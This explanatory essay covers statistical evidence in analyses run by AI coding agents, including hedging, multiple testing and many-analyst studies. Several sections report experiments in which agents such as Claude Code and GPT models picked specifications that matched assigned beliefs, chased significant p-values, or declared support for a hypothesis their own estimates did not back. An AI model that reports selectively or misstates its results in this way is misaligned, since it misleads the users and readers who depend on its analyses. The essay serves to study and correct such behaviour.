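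An accuracy score can hide this problem. Tayebi Arasteh also trained classifiers to flag weakly supported claims. The classifiers' median accuracy was 71%, but flagging every claim would have scored 73%.

Empty caution can also do harm. A patient who reads that a well-tested treatment "may help some people" could put off taking it. But a common caveat can still be useful. If most studies of a drug excluded pregnant women, a model should say so whenever a pregnant user asks about the drug, because that is relevant to her decision. High stakes can also justify more cautious advice, such as seeing a doctor before stopping a medicine, but they do not justify describing strong evidence as uncertain, because they do not make the evidence weaker.

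Hedges should therefore vary with the evidence and give the specific reason for doubt. A user who reads "I may be misremembering this figure" knows to look it up, while "The only trial had 40 patients" lets them see that looking it up won't settle the question. From the word "may" alone, the user can't tell whether checking would help, or whether the doubt comes from a small sample, an unrepresentative one or figures that describe only groups.

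For the trial with a p-value of 0.051, a model could report that 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and that the true difference could be anything from about zero to 16 points. It could add that drug A is the better choice if costs and side effects are similar. The answer should be practically the same with a p-value of 0.049. With ten times as many patients and the same recovery rates, the range would narrow to between 5.5 and 10.5 points, and the model should state plainly that drug A worked better for patients like these. If all the patients were under 40, it should still mention that.

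## Picking one result from many analyses

P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide nearly the same evidence, but only if the analyst chose both tests without looking at the results. Someone who runs many analyses and reports the best one can get a p-value of 0.01 from chance alone. Coding agents make this easy because they can run hundreds of analyses in an hour.

### The best of twenty

If an effect does not exist, a test for it has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

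A result chosen from many supports less than the same result planned in advance. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the analyst planned only this test, a significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the analyst instead ran 20 such independent tests and reports only that at least one was significant, that would happen 92% of the time if one of the 20 effects were real and 64% of the time if none were. The report therefore multiplies the odds that one of the effects is real by only 0.92/0.64, or about 1.4.

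The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. A reader has to know how many tests there were to apply it.

In an everyday example from Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Claude Code was asked whether a data set on the behaviour of 100 people contained any interesting patterns. It checked every pair of variables and reported the strongest link, between higher education and fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). If the data had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs. Even if none were related, the smallest of 45 independent p-values would average about 0.022, so this finding could easily be due to chance. Claude Code said that it had checked all the pairs, which lets a careful reader discount the result.

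### Many teams, one data set

Analysts can also search by testing a single hypothesis in many ways. To find out whether new packaging raised sales, the chain of shops could count items sold or revenue, include or exclude holiday weeks, and compare with last month or last year. These three choices give eight possible combinations, called specifications. Researchers call this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom". Specifications for the same question tend to give similar results, so trying 20 of them produces a false alarm less often than 20 independent tests would, but still more than 5% of the time.

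This problem can arise even when an analyst runs only one analysis. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". For example, an analyst may drop the holiday weeks because sales look odd, but would have kept them if sales had looked normal. The data have then influenced the choice of test, even though the analyst never compared two p-values.

Many-analyst studies measure how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data set. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe the best-known one, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another, 73 teams used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly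 negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' stated conclusions.

Coding agents disagree too. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation, and agents that made the same choice got almost the same answer. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it greatly, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. Agreement among agents that have read each other's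 work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

The choice of specification does more harm when it depends on what the analyst hopes to find. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief changes an agent's choices. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four disputed questions: whether immigration raises or lowers support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

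For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief, and another 20 received one stating the opposing belief. All 40 had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results as it worked, and then chose one of the 100 specifications as its final report.

The agents' reports followed their beliefs on all four questions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams whose views were known. Human teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for welfare, while those that opposed it tended to find that it lowered support. The average estimates of the two human groups differed by 0.028, and those of the two agent groups by 0.020, or 72% as much. The difference in statistical significance between the two groups was much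 larger for the agents than for the humans.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with people's attitudes. The two groups of agents still disagreed in the expected direction, by 0.008, so this gap must have come from how the agents chose their analyses.

### Why review did not catch it

A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed all 160 reports for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 of them (86%). Reports from the two sides passed about equally often. The results above include only the reports that passed this review. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the reports. Each report had three reviewers, and at least two of them passed it in 31 cases (78%).

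These pass rates do not show that each analysis was sound. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and GPT-5.4 matched their majority verdict on 28 of the 40 reports. If GPT-5.4 passed 86% of those 40, verdicts given at that rate but unrelated to the humans' would have matched the majority about as often. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen specification, so even a perfect reviewer could not have known that the agent had fitted 99 others.

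### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could trace the gap to two sources, exploration and selection. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Over the next nine, they increasingly explored different specifications, and their average estimates moved apart (exploration). When choosing what to report at the end, they favoured results that fitted their beliefs, which widened the gap further (selection). Both contributed substantially on all four questions.

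Two agents each fitted a simple model and found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. In their notes, the agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded this as a consistent negative effect, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response is defensible, but analysts who look for confounders only after an unwelcome result will tend to reach the results they want.

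The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the rate of new immigration tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief had 2.2 times the odds of using the rate of new immigration. A classifier given only the analysis choices predicted the sign of an estimate with an AUROC of 0.92.

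### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data. They collect a large set of specifications from agents with different beliefs, drop those that fail review, and calculate

m = 2 × min(share of results ≤ t, share of results ≥ t),

where t is the reported result. If 2% of the logged results are at least as low as the reported one, m is 0.04. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result would vary with new data, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how it would vary with a new analysis.

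For the immigration question, 4,392 specifications passed review, and 71% of them gave negative estimates. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned nearly three times the width of a typical confidence interval, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than sampling error did. Generating the whole set cost about $100.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

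That interpretation is possible, but people may also analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. A result with a low m-value can still be right. If most agents overlook the same confounder, the one analysis that corrects for it will look extreme.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) add in *Inference After Coding Agents* that the m-value depends on which beliefs the researchers give the agents. Adding agents with an extreme anti-immigration belief would make strongly negative results look more ordinary, even though the data and the reported analysis stayed the same.

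### When the verdict moves and the estimates do not

Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration question but got a different result. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under every prompt. Each run produced a table of all its estimates and a written verdict on whether immigration reduces support for social policy.

Telling the agents that they held an anti-immigration belief had almost no effect on the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. A prompt to confirm the hypothesis did have an effect, but mainly on Claude Code's verdicts:

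| | Claude Code, neutral prompt | Claude Code, prompt to confirm | Codex, neutral prompt | Codex, prompt to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant negative estimates | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Runs that declared support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With only 20 runs per prompt, the rise from 19% to 26% could be chance or a modest real shift. Neither would justify an increase from 2 verdicts of support to 18. Someone who read only Claude Code's conclusions would think the evidence had changed completely, although the results in its tables hardly differed between prompts.

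Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to missing decision rules, but their counts suggest that this explains little of it. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant, and none of those 11 runs declared support. With the prompt to confirm, only 8 plans stated a rule, but at least 6 of those 8 runs declared support. The bigger change may be that Claude Code stopped applying its rules, since the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from 10 to 2.

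Alizadeh and colleagues may disagree with Miao and colleagues about stated beliefs partly because their studies were designed differently. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of an agent's estimates, which leaves out the agent's selection of a final one. They also compared a belief with no belief rather than with its opposite. The two studies used different models as well, and later evidence suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

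Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with three models, after correcting errors in the published data file. With Sonnet 4.6, they closely reproduced the original result. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief. The 72% figure therefore describes an older model. Bertran and colleagues, who used still older models, also found that a stated belief alone made only a modest difference.

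### Rerunning the agent to measure selection

Newer agents may ignore an assigned belief and still prefer significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a way to measure this preference that uses an advantage agents have over people, which is that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again. The method has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value. The researcher saves the program that produced it.
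2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each. Some give a p-value at least as low as the original, and the rest give a higher one.
3. A fresh copy of the agent, with the same prompt, analyses each subsample from scratch.
4. The researcher counts how often the agent chooses the original analysis again in each group.

If the agent chooses the analysis for reasons unrelated to its result, it should choose it equally often in both groups. The selection multiplier, λ, measures any departure from this:

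λ = (probability of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this low) / (overall probability of choosing it).

The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ. For an analysis planned in advance, λ is 1, so the p-value stays the same. If an agent always reported the smallest of 20 independent p-values, a reported 0.05 would be corrected to 0.64, the same figure as for the 20 tests above.

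Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to a famous economic study. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after. The agents received these data and a request for a defensible but striking finding:

| Agent | Chose the analysis again, low p-value | Chose it again, higher p-value | λ | Reported p-value | Corrected p-value |
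|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

On the full data, GPT-6-Luna found that the higher minimum wage added about three employees per restaurant. In its reruns, the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents tried different specifications, including different measures of employment such as headcount or full-time equivalents. The agents chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. After a second model checked the first reviewer's verdicts, 99.5% of these analyses passed review, so almost all of the bunching came from analyses that looked sound individually.

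Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection. In 97% of its reruns, it declined to lead with the most striking finding. On the full data, it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data "would overstate the evidence".

Familiarity with the data may have helped, since Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its reruns. When Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data, Sonnet's λ was still only 1.01, although it named the economists in 11% of those reruns. The method also can't detect selection by earlier researchers. If they chose a specification because it gave a significant result, a model that learned this from published work may use the same specification every time and have a λ of 1.

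### The same model in a different setting

Sonnet 5.5 did worse on simulated data from a trial of an employment programme. The programme had no effect at all, but the data covered nine outcomes at two dates, and agents could also compare groups of participants. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for one compelling finding from each of 100 such data sets. They also had a model read the opening of each report for a concrete reason to doubt the finding, such as its failure to survive a correction for multiple tests. The last column, calculated from their counts, is a share of all reports:

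| Agent | Reported a significant effect | Reported one and gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 19% |

All of these effects were false. The two Claude models' answers often included a significant p-value followed by a plain warning that it was probably due to chance. Readers of those answers were much better informed than the first column suggests, but software that collected only the p-values would miss the warnings.

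Differences between the two tasks could explain why Sonnet selected among results in the simulated trial but not in the minimum-wage task. The minimum-wage task had one question and a well-known standard analysis, so Sonnet could settle on a specification and keep it. The simulated trial had no obvious outcome to report, but the request was for a single finding, so Sonnet had to choose one, and the size of the p-value was an easy way to do so. Agents may therefore be most likely to select results this way when a user uploads a file and asks what is interesting in it, as Kucharski did.

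The correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false findings on the simulated data from 98% to 5%, but it also missed some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a modest real effect on employment, the corrected test detected it 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test planned in advance. The method needs hundreds or thousands of reruns, and it assumes that the agent behaves similarly with smaller samples. It also doesn't correct for a user who runs an agent five times and keeps the answer they like best.

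### Reading a single AI-written analysis

A reader with only the final report can check whether the specification is reasonable and, if the code is available, whether it produces the stated numbers. They can also compare the verdict with the estimates, which would have shown that many of Claude Code's conclusions in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues did not match its results. But they cannot tell how many other specifications the agent tried, or whether it would have reported this one if the result had differed.

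The size of the p-value still helps in judging whether a selected result is due to chance. A result with p = 0.03 could easily be the best of a few dozen by chance alone. One with p = 0.00001 would survive a Bonferroni correction for a thousand tests, so chance is a poor explanation even after a long search, though the result could still depend on a questionable specification. One human team in the immigration study reported an effect 12 standard errors below zero, which very few of the agents' analyses matched.

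A log of every specification shows how many analyses the agent ran, whether the reported one is typical, and which choices change the answer. Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible specifications for ten published papers, screen them for validity before seeing any results, and run them all. Most specifications usually gave an effect in the same direction as the paper's. For eight of the ten papers, though, fewer than half gave an effect that was both in that direction and significant. The papers did not discuss most of the choices that affected the results most.

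Such a share depends on which specifications the agents listed, so it is not the probability that a paper is right. A specification that uses the data inefficiently can miss a real effect. If an agent adds 50 minor variations of one weak analysis, the share falls even though the evidence is the same.

Correcting a p-value for the number of analyses in a log is not reliable either. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 specifications and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The count ranged from 6 to 194 in its reruns, so the size of the correction depended on how long the agent happened to search. The specifications also overlapped heavily, so a correction designed for separate tests was too severe. On the other hand, the log omits analyses that the agent would have tried if the data had looked different. Calling the result worthless because of the 0.70 would be over-hedging,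 since the rerun method gave 0.053.

Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompt along with the code and data, so that readers can see if the agent was asked to confirm a hypothesis. Users who have not yet shown an agent their data can do better by asking for the specification and decision rule first, or by letting the agent explore one half of the data and test its chosen finding once on the other half. The p-value from the second half needs no correction for the number of patterns the agent tried on the first.
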